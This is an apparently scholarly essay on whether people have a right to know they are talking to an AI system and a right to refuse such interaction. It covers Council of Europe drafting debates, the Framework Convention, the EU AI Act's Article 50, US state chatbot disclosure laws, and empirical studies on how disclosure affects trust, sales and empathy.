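Some conversations are hard to classify as human or machine. An employee might answer a tenant by pasting in replies that a model suggests and changing a word here and there. The tenant is then formally dealing with a person, but the model wrote almost everything she reads.

### From an ethics statement to the Feasibility Study

The claim predates the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the European Commission, published a statement that put human dignity first among its principles for AI. The group concluded that there must be "(legal) limits" on passing off a machine as a person. The brackets suggest that it had not quite decided whether the law should set those limits.

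The group then gave a broader reason, which was that a relational conception of dignity, one that looks at people's social relations, requires people to know whether and when they are interacting with a machine. This requirement applies even where nobody is being deceived. If the housing association's chat window had no name or photograph, nobody would have tried to fool the tenant, but she still might not know what was answering her.

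In its discussion of privacy, the same statement mentioned a debate about two possible new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. It did not describe a right to know that one is dealing with a machine.

In January 2019 the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, issued guidelines on AI that recommend telling people when they are interacting with an AI application. The Council of Europe reprinted the guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). Its Feasibility Study restated the recommendation as a right in 2020 and cited the guidelines in a footnote.

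An unnamed commenter in the Council of Europe's 2021 working paper found two faults with that footnote. The guidelines cover only "data subjects", people whose personal data is processed, who already had a right to information under Convention 108. They also only make a recommendation and do not declare a right. The commenter wanted a "more substantial basis" for the provision. The first fault may matter little in practice, because most conversations with a chatbot involve some personal data, such as the tenant's address. The second is more serious, and it means the right to know depends heavily on the argument from dignity.

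### Does hiding a machine violate dignity?

The Feasibility Study did not spell out this argument, but its remarks about misleading people and treating them as objects suggest the following version:

1. Deceiving people about who is speaking to them uses them as objects.
2. A machine that talks to people without disclosing what it is deceives them.
3. Nobody may use people as objects.
4. Whoever runs the machine therefore owes them disclosure.

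The third premise is the object formula. The first premise is too broad as stated, because people often deceive each other about who is speaking without anyone calling it an attack on dignity. Call-centre workers use invented first names, and ministers sign letters their officials wrote.

Kant's account of lying helps narrow it down. His example was a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The borrower uses the lender for a purpose the lender has had no chance to accept or reject. A fraudster who runs a chatbot on a dating app and gets a lonely man to send money uses him in the same way. The tenant would have reported her boiler to a machine anyway, so the deception harms her much less. Her case becomes stronger if she drops a justified complaint because she feels sorry for Emma.

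Exceptions for the police also count against the broad premise that every hidden machine violates dignity. Both the Framework Convention's explanatory report and the EU AI Act allow for undisclosed systems in law enforcement. A police force might, for example, use a chatbot that poses as a child to catch adults who groom children. If the broad premise were true and dignity allows no exceptions, the police could not use this decoy however many children it protected. The German court's reasoning about hijackers might justify deceiving a guilty suspect, but the decoy will also talk to people who have done nothing wrong.

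The second premise depends on what people expect. Nobody thinks there is a clerk inside a cash machine, so a bank doesn't deceive anyone by failing to say that there isn't one. Chat windows are harder to judge because expectations are changing. A customer in 2015 would usually have assumed that a person was typing, while many customers now probably assume that they are talking to a machine. If everyone assumed this, an unlabelled chatbot wouldn't deceive anyone.

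However, people are not very good at telling whether they are talking to a machine. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a questioner could tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) turned this test into an online game that more than 1.5 million people played. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model, then guessed which. Players who talked to a model took it for a person about 40 per cent of the time.

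Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a more controlled experiment with 500 participants and five-minute conversations. Questioners judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human only 67 per cent of the time, so some were evidently suspicious of everyone. They judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to be human 22 per cent of the time.

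In a second study with 284 participants, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the same researchers had each questioner talk to a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who used internet slang. Without this instruction, they chose it only 36 per cent of the time.

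That difference matters for the argument about deception because the same model fooled most questioners only when someone had told it how to seem human. The models tested are now old, and newer ones are probably more convincing. The participants were also trying to spot a machine, whereas a tenant with a cold flat is concerned with her heating. But a company still has a good deal of control over how human its chatbot seems.

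The argument is therefore convincing when a deployer makes a machine seem human and gets something from people that they would not otherwise have given. It supports a ban on misleading people and a duty to disclose where they would otherwise be misled, but not the Turing proposal's unqualified version of the right. The relational conception of dignity could support that version only if a tenant's conversation about a boiler is the kind of social relation on which the tenant's dignity depends, which many tenants would doubt.

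### The 2021 dispute over a right or a duty

The subgroup that met in March 2021 had two drafts of the provision. Belgium's draft, as amended by the data-protection committee, gave every individual a right to be informed. The conference of international non-governmental organisations proposed instead that states require deployers to tell people they are interacting with an AI system "whenever confusion may arise". The conference still called this a right to know in its heading, although it conceded in its rationale that this was "not a right per se".

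Estonia asked, "But do we want to see this as a right?" It also asked whether users have a right, deployers have an obligation, or both, and whether the text needed to state both. It called this a question of style.

But the choice between a right and a duty has practical consequences. If the tenant has a right, she may be able to complain that the association hid what Emma was, even if this did her no harm. If the association only has a duty, it may be up to a regulator to act. A duty does have the advantage of specifying who must act. Belgium's draft originally paired the right with a duty on developers, with a note on whether "developers" needed a definition. The data-protection committee wanted to delete the duty.

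Canada noticed that the two drafts now had different standards. The duty to tell people applied only when confusion might arise, but the committee had deleted the mention of confusion from the right to be told. A person could therefore have had that right in cases where nobody had a duty to tell her.

Canada also asked who would decide when "confusion may arise". It could be each company, each government, or all the parties to a treaty under a common standard. Canada doubted that a common standard was feasible, because what confuses one person may not confuse another. An 80-year-old and her grandson could react differently to the same chat window. Letting each company decide would avoid the difficulty of setting a common standard, but a company that sells more when customers think they are talking to a person would have a strong incentive to find that nobody was confused.

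### The treaty's notification clause

Amoroso (2025), in *Is there a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention*, points out that the treaty's "zero draft" of June 2022 still contained a "right to know" that one is interacting with an AI system. The draft, which the chair of the negotiating committee proposed, listed this right among the procedural safeguards.

The final text of 2024 no longer includes this right. Under Article 15(2), each party "shall seek to ensure" that people are told when they are interacting with AI systems, "as appropriate for the context". A government therefore only has to try, and it has considerable freedom to decide which contexts call for a notice, which more or less answers Canada's question.

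The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) explains that the clause aims in particular to avoid manipulation and deception. A chatbot on a government website would probably require a notice. A system would not need one if it is obviously a machine from the context, or if a notice would defeat its purpose, as in some police work.

Article 15(1) guarantees procedural safeguards only where a system significantly affects people's human rights. The notification clause has no such threshold, so someone who asks a ministry's chatbot about opening hours may be entitled to a notice under national law, even though the answer will hardly affect her rights. The drafters separated the clause from Article 7, on dignity, so a state can comply with it without accepting any theory about why it is wrong to hide from people that they are talking to a machine.

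### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is much firmer. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed most of the high-risk rules, did not postpone it.

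Developers do not have to disclose that a person is talking to a machine if, given the circumstances, this would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". EU judges have long used a similar standard, that of the average consumer, in cases about misleading labels and advertisements. So the developer first judges whether people would be confused, but a regulator or court can overrule that judgement using a standard that does not depend on what the developer or any one customer thought.

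A system that would not confuse an average person may still confuse others. Under the Act's recitals, developers should therefore take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, if the system is also meant for them. A homework chatbot for eight-year-olds would need a notice that an eight-year-old can understand. The Commission must also issue guidelines under the Act on applying Article 50, and it began consulting on them in September 2025. Such guidelines help companies, but the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the article.

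The exception for law enforcement covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, but not systems that the public uses to report them. Police could therefore use an undisclosed AI decoy if the law authorised it, but people reporting a burglary to a chatbot would have to be told that it is a machine.

The duty falls on the developer, although the Feasibility Study proposed placing it on deployers. The developer can more easily build in a notice that every customer's chatbot displays. However, the housing association chose the name Emma and could perhaps hide the notice at the bottom of the page. If the association had the system built for it and runs it under its own name, the Act treats it as the provider. If it only uses someone else's product, the duty stays with the developer, which is less satisfactory.

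A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The tenant can complain to the national authority, but the article doesn't entitle her to compensation.

### Disclosure laws in American states

California passed its bot law in 2018, before the EU legislated. The law, in force since July 2019, forbids using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is a defence. Because the law requires an intention to mislead, it comes close to the argument from deception, but it leaves out most conversations. Emma isn't trying to influence a purchase or a vote, so the tenant would probably have no case.

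The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that such laws could endanger anonymous speech by people. If the authorities suspect that an account is a bot, its owner may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise. This risk is smaller under California's narrow wording than it would be under a rule covering every online account.

More recent laws focus on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. These chatbots became a political issue after suicides led to lawsuits against Character.AI and others. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. Operators need not do so more than once a day, but must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's law, in force since January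 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break.

Maine requires businesses to disclose any chatbot that might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah generally requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. In certain high-risk interactions, members of regulated professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked. A separate Utah law on mental-health chatbots requires disclosure before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks.

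| Law | Trigger | Timing | Who must act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, Article 15(2) | Interaction with AI, "as appropriate for the context" | Not specified | The state | None in the treaty |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction, unless AI use is obvious | By the first interaction | Developer | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California bot law (2018) | Intentional deception to influence a sale or vote | Not specified | Whoever uses the bot | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under unfair-competition law |
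| California companion law (2025) | A reasonable person would be misled, or the user is a known minor | Every three hours for known minors | Operator | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York companion law (2025) | Any companion interaction | At the start and every three hours | Operator | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah consumer law (2024, amended 2025) | A clear request, or certain high-risk professional services | On request, or at the start for those services | Business or professional | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
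| Maine chatbot law (2025) | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Not specified | Business using the chatbot | Remedies under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |

Only California's companion law clearly gives users something like a personal right, since anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for damages. Utah's rule is easy to follow and protects people who are suspicious enough to ask, but those people are the least likely to be fooled.

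New York's law seems to have a different purpose. Someone who has paid for an AI girlfriend already knows it is software, so a notice every three hours does not correct a false belief. The legislators were presumably worried that people who know they are talking to a machine may still get so absorbed that the knowledge stops affecting what they do.

### How disclosure changes what people do

Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can sharply reduce a company's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia to receive a sales call from an experienced employee, an inexperienced one, or a voice chatbot. When customers were not told that the chatbot was a machine, it sold as much as the experienced employees and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of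 the call reduced purchases by almost 80 per cent.

Customers who knew about the machine hung up sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script. The result shows that the caller's identity mattered a great deal to their decision, even if one concludes that they were prejudiced and missed a good offer. The argument from deception depends on this point. A company that hides the machine is hiding something that would have led most of its buyers to say no. The effect was weaker among customers with more experience of AI, so it might well be smaller today.

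*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar drawback to disclosure where nobody was selling anything. Nearly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought the bots were human. People who knew they were playing with a bot cooperated less, even after the bot proved to be a good partner.

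In that game, the deceived players were often better off. A supporter of disclosure has to accept that it can leave people worse off or show that this is avoidable, perhaps by asking people in advance whether they would mind not being told. Someone arguing from dignity cannot simply appeal to harm here, because the deception did not reduce the players' winnings.

The same pattern appears when people want sympathy. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation and receive a reply from either a person or a model, with a label that was sometimes false. The model's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues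 found across nine studies with 6,282 participants that people rated replies as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, even though a model had written them all.

However, a label does not always make people more careful. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them. The study tested written messages, not conversations, but it gives governments reason to doubt that a notice will prevent manipulation.

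### Does the user offend her own dignity?

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) that people who treat a chatbot as a conversation partner offend their own dignity, whether or not they know it is a machine. Disclosure would therefore not meet this objection.

The argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that dignity includes the authority to make demands on others. If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move without explaining that the world would be better with less pain in it, and he owes you either compliance or a good reason for refusing. By addressing him this way, you also recognise that he can understand a moral demand and make demands of his own. The recognition has to be mutual, because someone who accepts another's authority and gets no recognition in return is submitting to them.

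Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that current chatbots cannot give this recognition because they have no moral attitudes and cannot respond to moral reasons. A user who treats a chatbot as she would a person therefore lowers herself. They compare this to the case of Incitatus, the horse that the Roman emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. Having to ask for the horse's opinion and treat it as a colleague would have humiliated the senators. Telling them that Incitatus was a horse would not have helped, because they already knew.

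They accept some uses of chatbots, such as asking for the weather forecast in Oslo, which is like pressing a button on a cash machine. Asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable is more doubtful, because it treats the chatbot as if it could judge reliability. Asking for a better work schedule that doesn't "neglect" one's family raises the same problem. Rebooking a flight through a chatbot help desk is harmless, but complaining to one is not, because a person who complains wants someone to sincerely acknowledge the wrong. Asking for advice is worse, because human advisers take some responsibility for what they recommend. Companion chatbots are the worst case, because their purpose is to imitate friendship or love.

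The distinction between information and judgement is difficult to maintain. Chess players rely on a program's judgement of a position because it is usually right, without supposing that the program respects them. A user could rely on a chatbot's list of newspapers for the same reason. She might be foolish to do so if the list was poor, but it is hard to see how she would have debased herself.

Ordinary politeness is not obviously submission either. People say "please" to chatbots out of habit. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that thanking a toaster is harmless, but think it would be degrading if an employer insisted that staff thank the toaster and sound sincere. They attribute much of the difference to pressure. This is a good point, but it makes the employer responsible for the offence, and nobody is pressuring a person who chats to a machine for fun.

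People also form attachments that cannot be mutual in Darwall's sense. A baby cannot recognise its parents' moral authority, yet parents do not degrade themselves by getting up at night to comfort it. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that the parents are giving care, not treating the baby as an equal who can make moral demands. But what many users of companion chatbots do may also be closer to care or make-believe than to accepting the machine's authority. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that some users are consciously playing make-believe, but doubt that even these users can always resist the illusion.

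The paper accepts that there is evidence that chatbots benefit lonely people, but keeps its conclusion on the grounds that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect. This resembles the French government's position in the dwarf-tossing case. If a widower knows exactly what his chatbot is and sleeps better after talking to it, a stranger needs a very strong argument to tell him that he is violating his own dignity. Even if he is, a duty to oneself is a poor basis for a law that takes the chatbot away.

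The argument is stronger when applied to designers. Van der Rijt and colleagues conclude that companies should not design chatbots to imitate human agents. Their examples include a help desk chatbot that apologises and one that asks a customer who wants a human why she doesn't try talking to it first. Developers can remove these phrases without losing anything useful. The Framework Convention's explanatory report expresses some of the same concern, but neither the treaty nor Article 50(1) requires developers to make their chatbots sound less like people.

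The paper is most persuasive on complaints. The tenant wants her boiler repaired, but she may also want someone at the housing association to admit that three weeks in January is too long to wait. Emma can apologise immediately and repeatedly, but the apology means something only if a person at the association takes responsibility for it. A notice that Emma is an AI assistant would be honest, but the tenant would still have to argue with software if the website offered no other way to complain.

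## The proposed right to refuse interaction with an AI system

Once the tenant knows that Emma is a machine, she may want nothing more to do with it. The phrase "right to refuse" can cover four different claims she might make:

- Declining to interact means that she can close the chat window and nobody may force her to use it.
- A human alternative means that the housing association has to offer her a person to deal with instead.
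- Human review means that a person has to re-examine a decision, such as the low priority of her boiler, that a model made or informed.
- Reserving tasks for humans means that the association may not give certain jobs to a machine at all.

A right only to decline the AI system costs the association almost nothing, but it leaves the tenant with a cold flat. A human alternative is worth much more to her, but somebody has to pay for it. If she asks for human review, she hasn't refused the AI system, because it has already handled her case. Reserving tasks for humans removes the choice altogether, even for tenants who would rather deal with Emma than with front-desk staff.

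### The 2017 recommendation and the Feasibility Study

The Council of Europe was discussing a human alternative well before it began work on an AI treaty. In *Human rights in the robot age*, an expert report for a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), Van Est and Gerritsen (2017) argued for two new human rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact.

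PACE took up a narrower version that April. Its recommendation to the member governments, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), proposed guidelines that would recognise a right to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot, but only in the care and assistance of elderly and disabled people. PACE linked this right to respect for private and family life, a qualified right, rather than to dignity.

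The governments replied in October 2017 through the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in a document also titled *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. They noted the proposal and asked their human-rights steering committee to consider it when the committee next looked at an existing recommendation on older people, but they did not create a new right.

The Council of Europe's 2020 Feasibility Study reused PACE's phrase about a human being and a robot but left out the restriction to care. It made all four claims, in different parts of its list of principles.

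| Claim | PACE recommendation (2017) | Feasibility Study (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to interact | Only for profiling, location tracking and influence by a "coach" | Whenever the interaction can adversely affect dignity |
| Human alternative | In the care of elderly and disabled people | In general, unless "competing legitimate overriding grounds" exclude it; also human assistance, particularly in public services |
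| Human review | Not included | For decisions that an AI system made or informed |
| Reserving tasks for humans | Only the selection of people to kill or injure on the basis of mass-surveillance data | Tasks that would risk violating dignity if a machine did them |

The committee added to the confusion by labelling human review a "right to opt out". Its proposed right to refuse is also hard to reconcile with its view that dignity is inviolable. If an interaction with a machine would violate people's dignity, the deployer should not offer it, whether or not anybody refuses, and if the interaction does not affect dignity, the right does not apply.

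The right to refuse therefore matters mainly when the same interaction would offend one person's dignity but not another's. With the care robot, for example, one patient may feel humiliated and another relieved. The committee did not address whether the first patient's feeling alone is enough to trigger the right.

### The drafts of March 2021

The subgroup behind the Council of Europe's 2021 working paper collected four competing provisions on refusal, which differ mainly in who has to justify what.

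The conference of international non-governmental organisations proposed a right to choose not to interact with an AI system. The same sentence mentioned decisions that can significantly affect people's lives, but it was unclear whether an interaction also had to have such an effect for the right to apply. If not, anyone could refuse to interact with any system without giving a reason.

The data-protection committee offered an alternative under which nobody would be subject to interaction with an AI system unless the use was legitimate and lawful and had no negative impact on dignity or human rights. This would put a heavy burden on the deployer, because very few systems can be guaranteed never to harm anyone's rights.

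The non-governmental organisations also wanted people to opt in before a system was used on them. In "rare exceptions" where this was not feasible, people would be able to opt out and would receive clear instructions and information about alternatives without AI. The Feasibility Study had suggested this arrangement only for potentially harmful systems.

Finally, the data-protection committee proposed a right to object at any time, for reasons relating to one's own situation, unless the deployer had a legitimate ground that outweighed those reasons. Data-protection law already gives people a similar right over the use of their personal data. However, the draft contained a stray "not", so, read literally, it let people object only when the deployer did have an overriding ground.

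With that word removed, the right to object is the most workable of the four, because both sides have to give reasons that a regulator or court can compare. Its weakness is that a tenant, for example, may well give up before explaining to her landlord why she finds the chatbot humiliating.

Belgium drafted a separate right to human contact, which competing legitimate grounds or the nature of the service would override. The subgroup also considered PACE's narrower wording about elderly and disabled people. ALLAI, a civil-society group, thought the discussion focused too much on opting in and out. It pointed out that people who operate AI systems need autonomy too, for example when a doctor wants to depart from a model's advice because following it would harm a patient.

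### Luxembourg and Estonia on a general right

Luxembourg asked whether the right to opt out should depend on risk. It wrote that if autocorrect in a word processor counts as AI, it seems acceptable for some AI systems to offer no way of opting in or out. This is a strong objection to a right that covers every system, but it does not affect the version in the Feasibility Study, because correcting someone's spelling does not normally harm their dignity.

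Estonia did not think people should have a right to refuse every AI system, and wanted to treat businesses and public authorities differently. Someone who dislikes an online shop's recommendations can shop elsewhere, and Estonia thought legislators should be very careful about interfering with the shop's business model. It saw more merit in a right to refuse AI systems used by public authorities, but warned about the "additional burden of maintaining parallel possibilities".

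The distinction between public and private organisations makes sense for shops, but many private organisations are hard to leave. A tenant can't easily change landlords to avoid a chatbot, and an employee may have to use whatever software her employer chooses. How easily a person can go elsewhere is a better guide to when the right should apply than whether the organisation is public or private.

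Estonia was also correct that human review is not the same as opting out, and it blamed the confusion between them on a lack of checking in the Feasibility Study. It preferred review, at least for decisions made solely by AI. Canada suggested review as a safeguard where people could not opt in or out. Review costs less than a parallel service because most people will not ask for it, but it works only when there is a decision to re-examine. A later review would not help a care-home resident who doesn't want a robot to touch her.

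Estonia could not see the basis for a general right to human contact, but it called the version limited to elderly and disabled people "far better" because governments could apply it in practice. The data-protection committee wanted to delete that version as repetitive, and Luxembourg doubted that only these two groups should be singled out, since others, such as children, might also need protection. Estonia had the better drafting argument, because a hospital or care home can plan for a right to human care, but it is hard to say what a general right to human contact would require of a cinema or a bank.

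### Russia on the sources and the right to life

Russia checked the documents cited in support of the right to refuse and found no such right in them. A 2020 recommendation by the Committee of Ministers gives people who cannot opt out of a system, or who suffer for doing so, as an example of higher risk. Russia read this as a reason for safeguards, not for a right to opt out. The Council's guidelines on AI and data protection defend the freedom of human decision-makers not to follow a machine's recommendation, which protects the official, not the person the decision is about.

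Russia was right about both documents. The 2020 recommendation gives some support to a human alternative in public services, because it recognises that having no other option can harm people. A right to refuse any AI system would go much further.

Russia also asked why the drafters had cited the right to life, and whether it had "any special connection to human autonomy". The drafters had apparently carried over the Feasibility Study's combined entry on dignity, life and integrity without asking what each part contributed.

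The case law supports Russia's doubt. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a terminally ill woman wanted an assurance that her husband would not face prosecution if he helped her die. The European Court of Human Rights refused to derive a right to choose death from Article 2, and considered her autonomy under Article 8, on private life. The right to life is a good reason to keep dangerous AI systems away from patients, but that protection should not depend on each patient thinking to refuse them.

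*Pretty* offers another basis for a limited right to refuse. The judges observed that treating a mentally competent adult without consent would interfere with physical integrity, which Article 8 protects, even if refusing treatment might lead to death. A patient could therefore refuse surgery by a robot without needing a new right specific to AI, though she would not necessarily have a right to a human surgeon instead.

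### Should some tasks be reserved for humans?

Belgium's draft would have required states to reserve a task for humans if having an AI system do it would risk violating human dignity. The data-protection committee's representative did not see the point, arguing that a task that endangers human rights is a problem whoever performs it. Luxembourg agreed and added that the draft read as if humans were allowed to violate dignity. Russia thought the provision would be difficult to implement.

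The objection works for many tasks. A discriminatory decision about a benefit is wrong whether an official or a model makes it. But Belgium's draft was about tasks that become a problem *because* a machine does them. Telling a patient that she is dying might be one. A doctor who does this kindly does nothing wrong, but the patient may reasonably feel abandoned if the hospital leaves it to a chatbot that says the same words. Heyns similarly objected to autonomous weapons making the decision to kill, which he thought humans could sometimes lawfully make.

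Estonia asked which tasks Belgium's draft would ban machines from doing, and in which sectors and circumstances. The draft gave no examples, and without a list, a developer could not know in advance whether a product was legal. Canada's much softer alternative would have let states consider whether to reserve certain tasks for humans or make them subject to human oversight.

### What survived in the Framework Convention

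The Framework Convention includes none of the four drafts on refusal, nor the right to human contact. Human review fared best, as the explanatory report gives it as an example of the procedural safeguards in Article 15.

Article 14 comes closest to the right to object. States must ensure that people affected by certain systems get enough information to contest a decision and, "where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself". This lets a person argue that an authority should not have used AI on her, but does not let her refuse its use while the dispute continues.

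Nothing in the treaty specifically reserves tasks for humans. Under Article 16, states must assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, so each government can decide that no such use exists. The general article on dignity and autonomy could support a national right to refuse interaction with AI, but does not require one. The outcome, human review and oversight instead of a right to refuse, is close to what Canada, Estonia and Russia had asked for.

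### Shany's case for human interaction

Yuval Shany has made the fullest argument for going further. A right to a human decision and to human-to-human interaction is one of the seven rights in his proposed AI bill. As Shany argues in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, such a right could grow out of existing rules on automated decisions:

1. Several laws already restrict important decisions that a machine makes alone.
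2. One reason is dignity. Someone who decides another person's fate has power over them, so letting a machine decide can suggest that machines rank above people.
3. People also have important dealings with AI that involve no formal decision, such as medical care or teaching, and it can be hard to tell a decision from another kind of interaction.
4. In these dealings a human being can offer empathy, solidarity and friendship, which a machine cannot feel.
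5. People should therefore be able to choose a human being in sufficiently important interactions as well as decisions.

The point about rank is debatable. When a benefits office uses a model to reject a claim, the office has power over the claimant, and the model has no rank. The worry is more convincing if nobody in the office can overrule the model, but human review would solve that problem without the claimant needing a right to avoid the model.

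Empathy is a better reason for a human alternative, though a right to deal with a person does not guarantee kindness. A tired official may read from a script and hang up. Yet in experiments, people felt less heard once they believed a reply came from AI, which suggests that they value a person's presence separately from the quality of the words. Someone who has just lost a child may want another human being to know about it, even if a chatbot would phrase its condolences better.

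Shany also connects refusal with disclosure, suggesting that knowing one is dealing with a machine might be "meaningless" if one can do nothing about it. This claim is somewhat exaggerated, because a person who knows can still decide what to confide and how far to trust the answers. But it describes the tenant's position quite well if the notice about Emma comes with no phone number.

In his white paper, Shany limits the right. It would cover decisions on matters such as immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not the content of a social media feed. It would cover only sensitive interactions that can leave people feeling powerless, humiliated or anxious, such as those between doctor and patient, judge and defendant, or welfare officer and claimant. Humans and machines could share the work, and for decisions, an effective appeal to a person might be enough.

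Governments could also restrict the right by law for a legitimate reason, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate. Shany accepts that cost and scale can justify automation where people reasonably expect it, as with parking tickets or routine consumer complaints. The tenant might therefore have no right to deal with a person when she first reports a problem with her boiler, but she would have a stronger claim if the association left her without heating for weeks.

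These limits make the proposal practical, but reasonable expectations are an awkward basis for a human right. Shany describes the present as a transitional phase, in which people still regard contact with other humans as normal. If people get used to machines in hospitals, they will no longer expect a doctor, and the right could shrink because deployers had ignored it for long enough. But if being treated by a machine violates dignity, it should not become acceptable because people are used to it.

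He gives consent only limited weight. He thinks humans should handle part of any criminal case or life-and-death medical decision, even if the defendant or patient would accept a machine alone. In other cases, he would respect a clear preference for AI, given suitable safeguards. His bill also includes a right of access to AI systems, since patients may have good reason to demand a service that is better than a human one.

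Shany concedes that not every preference deserves to be a right and that a right to human interaction does not yet have broad political support. There is also little direct basis for it in existing law. Human-rights treaties ban "inhuman" treatment, but courts have not interpreted this to mean treatment by something that isn't human.

### Do people find AI less dignified?

If the right to refuse rests partly on how people experience machines, researchers should be able to study that experience by asking them. Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) gave 103 participants in Quebec 20 short stories about using a conversational AI in *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*. The stories covered five fields (health, business, social sciences and humanities, arts, and technology) and four kinds of help (decisions, communication, creativity and research).

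The researchers randomly assigned participants to read versions of stories with more or less human involvement. In one story, the reader starts a pastry business and needs a logo. In the version with more involvement, the AI offers several logos, and the reader chooses one and asks a graphic designer friend for advice. In the other version, the AI produces one logo and the reader uses it immediately. After each story, participants rated their sense of control, their trust in the AI, whether it was appropriate for the AI to decide, how respectfully it would treat them, and how much it would recognise their human nature.

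More human involvement increased people's sense of control, from roughly 4.6 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. It made no significant difference to either measure related to dignity. Ratings for respectful treatment were high in both groups, at around 4 out of 5.

The field mattered more. Participants trusted AI least in health, where they also thought it least appropriate for AI to decide, rating it about 3 out of 7, compared with 4 to nearly 5 in the other fields. They felt that the AI would recognise their human nature slightly less in health than in business.

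This study is weak evidence against a right to refuse. The participants imagined using AI voluntarily, and the added human involvement was often their own or a friend's. Their situation was unlike that of a claimant who cannot get past a government chatbot. Judging from the reported statistics, the main comparisons also used complete answers from only 50 to 56 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on dignity.

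A 2022 study by Paul Formosa and colleagues is more relevant to refusal because it compared human and AI decision-makers directly. As Zinopoulos and colleagues summarise it, participants read about 20 medical stories in which a person or an AI made a diagnosis or allocated resources. They consistently preferred the human decisions and found the AI decisions more dehumanising. They also trusted the AI more when the outcome was good, so some of people's stated concern about machines may be disappointment with the result.

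Larger surveys have measured preferences more directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022, and 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their health-care provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis. A year later the consultancy Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers, and 64 per cent said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person.

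AI has improved greatly since then, and opinions may have changed. Both results show that many people want to deal with a human being, but not how much longer they would wait or how much more they would pay to do so. Gartner's finding also suggests that many people want the option to leave the chatbot more than they want it removed.

Many participants in public discussions in the Netherlands worried about the quality of social contact, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* (2026). One of their fears was that AI would promise contact while making it less meaningful without people noticing. A right to refuse offers little protection against this, because people who gradually replace their friends with a chatbot choose to have each conversation.

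### Five cases

A right to refuse autocorrect is easy to provide, because the writer can switch the function off, but it has little value. The non-governmental organisations' draft would have let the "subjects" of a system opt out as well as its users, and a person who receives an autocorrected letter is arguably affected by the system. Read literally, the draft might have given that person a right to letters written without autocorrect. A human alternative or human review would make even less sense here.

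A benefits helpline is the strongest example of why people need a human alternative. Suppose a woman's disability payment stops and a chatbot answers the only phone number. She has no other office to go to, and if she hangs up she loses the money. The right to refuse the chatbot is useless to her unless she can also reach, within a reasonable time, an official with the power to review her file and correct a mistake. An office that makes everyone who asks for a person wait four hours is not really offering an alternative.

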